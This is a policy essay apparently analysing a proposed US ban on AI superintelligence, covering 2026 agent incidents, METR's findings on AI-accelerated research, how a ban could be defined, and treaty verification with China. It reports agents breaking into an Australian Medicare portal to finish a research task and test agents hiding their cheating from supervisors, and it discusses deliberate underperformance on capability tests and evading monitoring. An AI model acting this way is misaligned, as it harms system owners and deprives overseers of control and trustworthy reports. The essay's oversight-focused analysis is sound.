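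"Meddling" fairly describes an attempted hack but not the reading of public SEC filings. It is more worrying that an outside group found things OpenAI had not announced. Huamani and Burke report that Transluce alerted OpenAI to new details about its agents' activities on government sites. Since OpenAI learned these details from outsiders, it can't promise that it knows about every incident.

El-Sayed's third example is that agents "hacked the Australian Government's public health system." The target was narrower than that suggests. On June 19, OpenAI was using an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare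 breach* (2026).

The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, or had deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information, but that investigations were continuing (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026).

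The delay angered Albanese most. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, nearly two months after it happened, while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." OpenAI told Australia on September 10, in an email to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff did not see the email until the next day, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. El-Sayed's proposed 24-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about four weeks earlier, if the deadline ran from when OpenAI documented the breach.

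The Australian case did little damage, but it is the most informative of the three about control. The Hugging Face models were taking a hacking test, so their hacking is not surprising. The agent in June only had to find out about medical spending, and it broke the law to do so. An agent that treats access restrictions as obstacles to finishing its work could do much more harm with a more important task and better skills. This is roughly the failure Christiano describes, in which training teaches a model to get results but not which ways of getting them are unacceptable.

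The incidents came to light partly because the companies looked for them, and they occurred among an enormous number of runs. If one run in a hundred million went badly wrong, five billion runs would produce fifty incidents. That rate would be excellent for almost any other software. Whether it is good enough for AI depends on how much harm the worst of the fifty could do, which increases as models become more capable.

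### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

The evidence on how fast AI is improving comes mostly from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the horizon on mostly software tasks was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported in November 2026 that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

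At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year. If a model can do 27 hours of work today, one released a year from now could do 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and a model that succeeds only half the time is not reliable enough for most employers. The new tasks also have answers that METR can check, unlike much of what managers, diplomats or generals do. But METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

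METR also looked at whether AI is accelerating AI research. Between August and October, a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which means that without it Anthropic would be working at perhaps 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice.

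Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, but that figure is imprecise. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other laboratories. Progress on tasks with clear answers also may not carry over to everything else a model does.

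Outsiders can't check most of the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. That may well be a good reason, since publishing evidence that helps competitors go faster could increase the danger. But Congress then has to rely on METR's word, and METR itself says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

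Anthropic's statements changed over the autumn. Its public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, but still below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company added in the private version that it seemed plausible the overall effect did exceed two. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. That is trivially different from 2, but the public report would have given readers a more reassuring impression than the private one.

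METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. On November 10, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models, and the policy allows either basis.

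The filing is weak evidence by itself, because a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to make its technology sound powerful, and its lawyers have reasons to list every risk. METR's assessment strengthens it, since METR has no shares to sell and reached a similar view from the data.

People still direct the research, so none of this is recursive self-improvement in the full sense. In a runaway process, each improvement in AI would speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner. If AI instead doubled the speed of research once and the effect stopped there, Anthropic would do two years' work every year, and regulators would have half as much time as they expected. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which leaves a runaway possible but doesn't show that one will happen.

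The speed of AI progress matters to El-Sayed's argument even if no runaway ever starts. A new federal agency could easily need two years to hire staff and write rules. At twice the old pace, AI would make four years' worth of progress in that time, more than separates GPT-4 from the models that broke into Hugging Face. His claim that companies are moving faster than the people meant to oversee them is among the best supported in his platform.

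### How skeptics read the same record

Some of El-Sayed's opponents deny that there is a problem. He says that Trump has called the existential threat a "hoax" and that Rogers dismissed concerns about AI as "fearmongering." The confirmed breaches make it hard to dismiss all the concerns this way. A more careful skeptic would accept that the incidents happened and dispute what they imply.

A skeptic would argue roughly that when AI agents got into computers they weren't allowed to use in 2026, people found out, repaired the systems and tightened the tests, and that criminals do far more damage by breaking into hospitals and government databases every week. To cause human extinction, an AI would have to pursue some harmful aim over a long time, hide it from its developers, survive their attempts to shut it down, and then gain the physical means to kill billions of people who were trying to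 stop it. There is some evidence of agents ignoring limits and of developers failing to notice, but almost none for the later steps.

This is a good objection to treating the incidents as early versions of a world-ending catastrophe. None of the three involved weapons, though El-Sayed moves from them within a few sentences to rogue agents "triggering a global nuclear crisis or deploying bioweapons." But missing evidence is less reassuring here than it would be for a disease or a car, because if the last steps ever happened, nobody could use the evidence afterward. The skeptic's example also gives some reason to worry, because criminals are limited by how many skilled hackers they can recruit, while anyone with enough chips can run another thousand agents.

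Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, reject both the fatalism they see among AI safety researchers and the dismissiveness they see among cybersecurity experts, The News International reports. They argue that alignment alone isn't enough to ensure safety. They would add human oversight and monitoring in case a model misbehaves, use AI to defend against AI attacks, and prepare power grids and other infrastructure to recover from attacks that succeed. They think quick action could give defenders the advantage.

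Little of this requires a pause, but much of it would still be worth doing during one. It is well suited to incidents like those of 2026, since better monitoring might have caught the Australian breach within hours. It would help less against the system Hubinger worries about, which would be better than its monitors at the tasks they check. Kapoor and Narayanan did not respond directly to Hubinger's 10 percent figure.

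Skeptics can also say, correctly, that none of the extinction estimates is a measured frequency. Actuaries can estimate a 40-year-old's chance of dying next year from records of millions of 40-year-olds, but no such records exist for civilizations that build superintelligence. If humanity is still here in 2036, that won't show that Hubinger was wrong, because he didn't put the odds of extinction at even or higher. It won't show whether the superforecasters' 0.38 percent was right, either. People who reject the high estimates as guesswork therefore can't treat the low one, or zero, as a fact.

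In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If they are right, Congress has about two decades before such AI arrives, and it could spend several years studying the problem before ordering anyone to stop.

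The word "every" makes that milestone very demanding, though. An AI that beat the best programmers, chemists and lawyers but was mediocre at running a kindergarten would not meet it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in September and warned that systems don't need to match humans at everything to be dangerous, Maxwell reports. The panel also answered before the Hugging Face breach and METR's latest findings. Its dates are a reason to doubt that every office job will disappear by 2030, but they are much weaker evidence about when an AI might become able to do AI research without people, or to attack a power grid.

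The case for a pause depends heavily on which estimate of the risk is used. On the earlier assumption that a year's delay would lead to five million deaths through later cancer cures, a one-year pause would need to cut the chance of extinction by about one-sixteenth of a percentage point to offset those deaths. That is less than a hundredth of the total risk if the total is 10 percent, but about a sixth of it if the total is 0.38 percent, which is a lot to expect from one year. People who accept the low estimate can therefore reasonably oppose a pause, while people who accept Hubinger's would need a strong reason to think a pause would achieve almost nothing before opposing it.

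## Whether a ban could be defined and enforced in the United States

Even people who accept the high estimates need a law that prosecutors can apply. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would send people to prison for building or deploying superintelligence, so engineers would need to know in advance which systems are illegal. One way to test the definition is to apply it to a model people already use.

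### Whether the ban would cover Astra

Greg Brockman said OpenAI's Astra model might qualify as AGI. In their early summary, Sanders and Casar proposed banning any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, but they did not specify which humans or which tasks.

Any leading chatbot can write a computer program or translate a contract into Japanese, and most adults can do neither, so a ban based on a comparison with typical adults would probably make Astra illegal. Professionals are a harder standard. The best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's tests. That might count as matching professionals, who presumably fail at some long tasks too. A court could learn much less from that figure about whether a model could run a restaurant for a year or settle a strike.

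The table gives rough verdicts under the "match or exceed" wording. They are judgments, since the sponsors named no test.

| Astra compared with | Tasks at a computer that take a few days at most | A list that adds year-long work and dealing with people |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | Covered | Probably covered |
| An experienced professional in each field | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
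| The best person in each field | Covered on some tasks, but perhaps not a broad range | Not covered |

The choice of comparison could shift the date the ban takes effect by decades. Under the loosest reading of the summary, the ban would apply on the day it became law, but the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert did not expect AI to beat top professionals across the board until 2050.

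The bill, which the sponsors unveiled on September 23, sets a higher threshold. Stan reports that it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance "in most domains or tasks," so equaling a professional would no longer be enough. Astra would probably be legal if a court compared it with professionals, but it could still be banned if the court compared it with typical adults. El-Sayed's phrase, AI that "outthinks humans across most tasks," also leaves unclear which humans to use for the comparison.

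"Most" also requires a way to count tasks. Writing software could be one task or a thousand, depending on who makes the list, and a list based on occupations would give more weight to nursing and sales than one based on university subjects. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation, the definition of superintelligence in S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, includes both superhuman performance and long-term autonomous operation. That would help Astra's case, because 27 hours is a long time for a programming task but a short time in a job.

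If a court decided that Astra was superintelligent, the new department would supervise its destruction rather than let OpenAI wait out the pause, and businesses that relied on the model would have to replace it. The engineers who trained Astra could not be punished for that work, because the Constitution bars Congress from punishing people for something that was legal when they did it. But keeping Astra online after the law took effect would count as a new deployment. The sponsors presumably don't intend this outcome, since Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. They could prevent it by naming the comparison group in the bill and requiring the department to publish the list of tasks.

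### Capability, compute or behavior

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires a yearly review of its definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the factors for that review, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

A line based on measured capability is closest to what people fear, but it does badly on all three counts. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a company might discover only after training that it had committed a crime. The tests are also disputed. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no measure like a thermometer, on which every degree is the same size. One more point on a benchmark might be a trivial gain or an important one.

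A law can work without such a scale, however. A driving test separates people who may drive from people who may not, without measuring how much better one driver is than another. A bigger problem is that companies, which now want their models to score well, would want them to score just below the legal limit under a ban, and could train a model to do worse on the listed tasks. Testers would need access to the model's training records to catch this.

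Training compute is much easier to use. Before a training run starts, a company knows roughly how many operations it will take, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the time they ran. California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as National Law Review explains, and S. 2938 uses the same number. Stan reports that the Sanders–Casar pause would start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of that.

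New data from Anthropic suggest that the higher number is already out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A 10^26 threshold would miss all of these models, though it might still cover the most powerful ones. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong forum in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

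The bill's lower threshold, 10^25 operations, would cover more of them. Outside researchers have estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the pause would apply to new models trained with half as much computing. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at ordinary efficiency, that much computing costs about $14 million, which many startups could afford.

Better algorithms make any fixed limit on operations less effective, because they let a company get the same performance from fewer operations. Nesov guessed that improvements available in 2026 had cut the number needed by about two-thirds. If that happened every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and would soon drop below the bill's threshold. The pause would not prevent this, because researchers could keep improving algorithms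 in experiments too small for the law to cover. If the pause lasted three years, a company might be able to build a model as powerful as today's without breaking the law.

Small projects might not benefit as quickly from algorithmic improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 10 percent more efficient. This is more reassuring about hobbyists than about a well-funded company that wants to stay just under the limit.

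A fixed threshold can also cover too much, because as chips get cheaper, more developers will cross it, including some whose models are far from the frontier. California reviews its definitions every year for this reason, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). S. 2938 would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it, and AI might advance by several generations before Congress acted.

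In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a different measure, *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. A lower loss means a better model. Kaplan thinks the measure is useful but has drawbacks as a basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practice tasks and learn from their scores. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, Radar Digital reports. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

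Developers would find it harder to avoid a threshold based on spending by using better algorithms. House Bill 4668, in El-Sayed's state, would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. If a company trained a frontier model for $14 million, the bill could still cover it. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries, but tax authorities have long dealt with that tactic.

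Defining a ban by dangerous behavior can also make it too broad. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban AI with the capacity to deceive humans, which existing models clearly have. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. Any model that can write a convincing con man for a crime novel also has the capacity in some sense. A workable rule would have to be based on how often a model deceives people in normal use.

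That rate is hard to establish when it is low. To be 95 percent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million cases, testers need about three million trials with no failures, and the model must not behave better because it has noticed the test. Behavior rules can also be too narrow. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law did not cover the OpenAI hack. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, which probably explains the gap.

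Radar Digital reports that Anthropic wants to combine tests of finished models' capabilities with measures of how well the models evade monitoring and the share of work on new models that AI does. That combination suits regulators, who can weigh several kinds of evidence before they block a model, but a jury needs a simpler test. Congress could use compute and spending to decide who needs a license, and make it a crime to train a large model without one. Similarly, a company that sells an unapproved drug breaks the law whether or not the drug is harmful, so prosecutors don't have to win a scientific argument about its safety. The bill already includes part of such a system, because companies would need a charter from the department after the pause.

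### How much of the research AI may do

El-Sayed also wants to stop AI from taking control of frontier research. Kaplan, whose company is close to that point, partly agrees. He wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight."

AI already writes much of the code at leading companies, so a cap on its share would outlaw ordinary work. It would also miss much of the danger, because people could write the code for a design that a model had invented.

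Regulating who makes the research decisions would be more useful. A model that writes code for a researcher's experiment is an assistant, but one that chooses the questions, interprets the results and launches new experiments for weeks, with only occasional checks by employees, has taken control in El-Sayed's sense. A regulator could require a named employee to set the goal of every project and to approve each large experiment and every change to the next model's training.

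The approval could easily become a formality. An employee who approved 10,000 experiments in an eight-hour day would spend less than three seconds on each. The rule would therefore need to limit how much work one person may approve, and inspectors would have to ask some employees to explain what they had approved.

The inspectors would also need good records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log everything its chips do. The log for a research job would identify its owner, code and data, any agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it launched. An inspector could trace the work back from a finished model to see where people had made the decisions and where agents had. That would be strong evidence about who was running the research.

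Dean and Larsen designed the log mainly to measure how much of its computing a company uses to make models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from about two-thirds to 20 percent when a company slows down. The company would publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as other work. An outside auditor would check them.

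Dean and Larsen admit that it is "hard to give a crisp definition" of capabilities work. They also think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, perhaps by renting chips elsewhere or mislabeling its projects. Some customers' contracts forbid keeping transcripts, so auditors could not read what those customers had asked a model to do. Dean and Larsen think that with extra safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent.

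A 6 percent error could hide a lot of computing power, although it would be excellent in most audits. If a company had computing power equal to a million H100 chips and auditors lost track of 6 percent of it, the missing share would equal 60,000 chips. Those could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks, enough to train a model like most of the Claude models of 2026. The audit could reliably show that a company had slowed down overall, but it could not rule out a hidden training run.

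Logs would work better for enforcing the delays that Amodei wants the law to require before a company uses a new model for research. An auditor would need to know only when training ended and when the model first appeared in a research job. A mandatory delay is much weaker than the ban El-Sayed wants, but a violation would be far easier to prove.

Companies have started to publish some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who would check such figures. Government inspectors could also demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's published assessment, but even METR found much of it ambiguous. Prosecutors would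 struggle to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that AI had "taken control" of a laboratory, but they could more easily prove that a company had kept false logs or skipped a required approval.

### Old models, foreign laboratories and secret projects

No law can recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it. If the ban covered such a model, a student who ran it at home might count as deploying superintelligence. Congress would probably have to exempt models released before the law took effect and concentrate on new ones. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would do something similar, since it defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system. The exemption would leave a gap, because people could keep improving the old models, but doing so on a large scale would require a lot of chips.

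A company could also move its research to a friendlier country. American courts assume that a federal law applies only at home unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so the bill would have to cover Americans' work abroad explicitly. Federal rules already bar American companies from bribing officials in other countries, and since 2022 they have required Americans to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Similar rules for AI would not stop foreign researchers, but a company that wanted to keep its American customers, employees and investors would find it hard to leave.

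Secret domestic projects are a more serious problem than they seemed before Kaplan published his figures. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN called the low training requirements "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, and another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed. Ten thousand H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about ten months. They would cost a few hundred million dollars and draw roughly 15 megawatts. That is below the 20-megawatt threshold in Sanders's data center bill, though the bill's separate rule for AI sites might still cover them.

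The researchers on a secret project would be harder to hide than its chips. Each skilled recruit would risk prison by taking part and could report the project instead. Chip sellers could keep records of large buyers, as El-Sayed's June platform would require. A legitimate company would also have trouble making money from a model it could never admit to owning. These deterrents would work well against businesses, but less well against a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service that wanted the model for its own use.

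### What the courts might strike down

The vague definition is probably the bill's biggest constitutional weakness. Criminal laws must give people fair notice of what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law because judges could not tell which crimes it covered. An executive accused of building AI that beats humans at "most" tasks would cite that case. A ban on training above a stated number of operations without a license would be much less vulnerable to that challenge.

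Companies could also argue that the ban violates free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court that covers Michigan held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court added that national security interests can outweigh that protection. A ban on publishing AI research would therefore be harder to defend in court than a ban on running a huge training job. Model weights fall in between, since they are information but people don't read them to exchange ideas.

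Surprise inspections of AI laboratories might require warrants. The Supreme Court has allowed searches without a warrant in a few closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it refused to add hotels to the list, and it might also refuse to add AI laboratories. Congress could avoid much of the problem by letting a company ask a judge to review a demand for records before complying. Inspectors could get warrants for emergencies.

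If the government destroyed a company's model, the company might demand compensation. Precedent favors the government when it is stopping a dangerous activity. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court let Kansas ban alcohol production without paying a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value. Dissolving a company would be more unusual, partly because most American corporations get their charters from states. None of these objections would clearly defeat a carefully written ban, but any of them could delay enforcement for years if a judge suspended the law during a lawsuit.

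### Too few inspectors, and research that needs dangerous models

An agency would have to compete for staff with companies that pay top researchers millions of dollars a year. A shortage of experts could weaken enforcement and also prolong the pause, which Stan reports would last until the new department was "fully staffed" and had set clear rules. Federal agencies often have vacancies for years. If a court read "fully staffed" literally, the whole industry would stay paused as long as the department lacked enough experts.

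The government could rely partly on outside experts. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office defines "independent verification organizations" among its terms for governing frontier AI. A small METR team needed only 11 weeks to assess research at Anthropic, so a few good groups could cover the largest companies. But an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were with mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The agency should therefore choose the auditors and collect the fees itself.

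Safety researchers sometimes train a model to be deceptive to find out whether their tests can detect the deception. The bill's ban on AI that can deceive humans could make this a crime. A pause would also keep these researchers from studying new generations of models.

American law already handles similar conflicts with licenses. Scientists may study heroin or dangerous germs if they register with the government, secure their laboratories and accept inspections. Congress could license a few laboratories to build deceptive models small enough that an escape would do little harm. This would protect much of the research, but not the part that needs models more capable than today's best.

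A broad exemption for safety research would create a large loophole, since a company could describe nearly any experiment as an attempt to make AI safer. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for instance, makes it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any project that does both as capabilities work. In their example of a company that has not slowed down, only 4 percent of computing goes to other research. Their rule would be hard to abuse, but it could also stop some of the work that might show when a pause could safely end.

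## Whether China would join, and how a treaty could be checked

An American law would not restrict what laboratories in China train, and a superintelligence that escaped from one of them would endanger Americans as much as one that escaped from OpenAI. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported on December 7 that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei would back only a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Amodei called the chances of that "very low" but said "we should try," according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

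### The terms El-Sayed set out in June

El-Sayed proposed an international treaty on June 29 in AI Under Democracy, a text published by his Senate campaign. The "binding compute-threshold treaty" would have the authority to pause dangerous development. It would come with a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, a rule keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, and a broad dialogue on catastrophic risk, modeled on Cold War cooperation to verify nuclear agreements. In a separate plank, he said governments should be able to trace AI chips across borders, just as "we don't sell nuclear centrifuges without knowing the buyer."

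El-Sayed wanted to pursue the treaty through the "Bletchley framework" and the network of national AI safety institutes. The framework is named after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but did not commit to stopping anything. China was not a founding member of the institutes' network.

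The nuclear clause would probably be the easiest to agree on. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side gave up anything it wanted, and neither accepted inspections. The ban on autonomous weapons would be much harder to agree on, because both militaries are developing them. Disputes over it could delay an agreement on superintelligence.

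The June terms do not name China or ban superintelligence. A treaty with China that matched El-Sayed's October plan would have to go much further, requiring both countries to stop training frontier models, agree on a definition of superintelligence, and outlaw it permanently. The pause and the bans in the plan that Avachat posted are rules for developers and American regulators. El-Sayed builds on the Sanders–Casar bill, which would direct the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere, so he presumably shares that aim. The parts of his December 3 statement that Stanton quotes mention neither China nor a treaty.

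El-Sayed has not offered a draft treaty, and he could not negotiate one as a senator, since that is the president's job. But others have worked out what such a treaty might contain.

### A draft with numbers in it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most detailed treaty proposals. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous AI research, while letting people keep using today's safe AI. The limits would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. El-Sayed's ban has no such end point, so China would have to commit to more under a treaty based on it.

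The draft would monitor training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit those above 10^24. It would also cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together fit in two servers and cost about as much as a house.

The cluster limit would let inspectors mostly ignore small owners, because anyone who stayed under it would have to run their chips for years to break the training limit. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but training typically uses only about 40 percent of that, so sixteen chips manage about 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. At that rate, they would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and almost five years to reach 10^24.

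The table extends the sum to the American proposals, at the same efficiency and $2 an hour for each chip.

| Operations | Time on 16 H100s | Approximate cost | What begins at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 18 days | $14,000 | Monitoring under the draft agreement |
| 10^24 | 5 years | $1.4 million | Prohibition under the draft agreement |
| 10^25 | 50 years | $14 million | The Sanders–Casar pause |
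| 10^26 | 500 years | $140 million | California's law and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill |

The draft is far stricter than anything in Congress. Its limit is about a twentieth of the computation GPT-4 is thought to have needed in 2023. A run of 10^22 operations costs only about $14,000, so many university research groups would have to report their work to an international body.

A low limit leaves a margin for improvements in algorithms. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and 10^26 is a hundred times the draft's limit. If researchers cut the number needed by two-thirds every year, as one commentator guessed they had in 2026, a developer could match a 10^26 model within the limit in a little over four years. The draft's restrictions on research are supposed to prevent this, but they would be the hardest part to enforce, because it is easier for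 inspectors to count chips than to tell whether someone has thought of a more efficient way to train a model.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, but warned that better AI or new methods could weaken it. They also said the political will did not yet exist. AI has advanced a great deal in the year since, so the same limits would now give less protection.

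*AI 2040*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors, offers another plan for delaying superintelligence through a joint American and Chinese slowdown. Kokotajlo discussed it on a Lawfare podcast.

### Registering chips and inspecting them

Any government that joined the draft agreement would have to find its large clusters, register them, and keep them where inspectors could monitor them. It would also have to account for new chips as they left the factory. Otherwise a country could declare every chip it owned when it joined and secretly buy more later.

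The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a close precedent for monitoring factories. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, about 2,700 in all. American inspectors then watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors under an AI treaty would have few factories to watch.

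The most important chip factories, however, are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Beijing would object to any treaty that treated Taiwan as a country, and Taiwan would object to Chinese inspectors. Diplomats have handled a similar problem before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has monitored Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades, although Taiwan is not a member.

After counting the chips, inspectors would have to find out how they were being used. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed for weeks, while serving a chatbot's customers needs much less communication between servers. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups of servers so that the site could run existing models but would be too slow to train big new ones. They could also have the site record its calculations, then rerun a random sample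 on trusted machines and compare the results.

Both governments would worry about spying. An inspector in an American data center might learn how to copy a model worth billions of dollars, and China would expect some inspectors to work for American intelligence. Equipment that confirmed only whether a site was within the limit would help, but each side would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

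The draft would also let inspectors investigate suspected violations at undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, even when governments accused each other of cheating. Governments may fear that a search that found nothing would embarrass them or provoke a demand in return. An AI treaty might work better if its technical staff ordered inspections routinely, without waiting for one government to accuse another.

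A governing council of member countries would oversee this staff. The most sensitive question for any such council is whether the United States and China could block action against themselves. If they could, the council might be useless in the cases that mattered, but if they couldn't, both might refuse to join. The chemical weapons treaty has a useful compromise. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it, so one powerful country can't prevent an inspection by itself.

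### What a cheater could hide

No inspection system would catch everything. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft's training limit in about a month and would fit easily inside an ordinary building. The resulting model would still be far behind the ones people use today. In the 1980s, American officials judged a treaty verifiable if they could detect a militarily important violation in time to respond, even if they missed minor ones. By that standard, a hidden cluster of this size might be tolerable.

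A serious attempt at superintelligence would probably be larger. If it took 10^27 operations, more than ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used, a government would need about 80,000 H100s and 120 megawatts of electricity to finish in a year. That is enough electricity for roughly 100,000 American homes. Satellites can spot buildings, power lines and waste heat on that scale, though a state that owned its power grid could hide the site inside a steelworks or spread the work among several places. More efficient chips would also shrink the site.

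A government might be able to cheat without a large training run. It could run thousands of copies of an existing model on hidden chips and have them look for better algorithms. This might come close to recursive self-improvement, which El-Sayed wants to ban, without breaking the training limit until the last step. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching it if they monitored all large clusters, including those that only run models.

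They would also need to know how many chips existed when the treaty began. Jensen Huang acknowledged in December that smugglers had been getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Even the Chinese government may not know where some of those chips are. If China declared a million chips but owned 1.1 million, the United States would have trouble proving it, and the 100,000 undeclared chips would be enough for the secret project described above.

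China would be better than the United States at keeping secrets. American employees can talk to reporters, members of Congress can hold hearings, and public companies have to tell investors what they spend. Chinese researchers who exposed a state project would take a much greater personal risk. American negotiators would therefore need more inspections in China than China might think it needed in the United States, but a treaty would probably have to give both sides the same inspection rights.

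The worst precedent is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest germ weapons program in history. Western governments suspected a program, but they learned its full scale only after Soviet scientists defected. The dialogue on catastrophic risk that El-Sayed proposed in June would have to lead to real inspections before a ban on superintelligence deserved much confidence.

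### The talks between Trump and Xi

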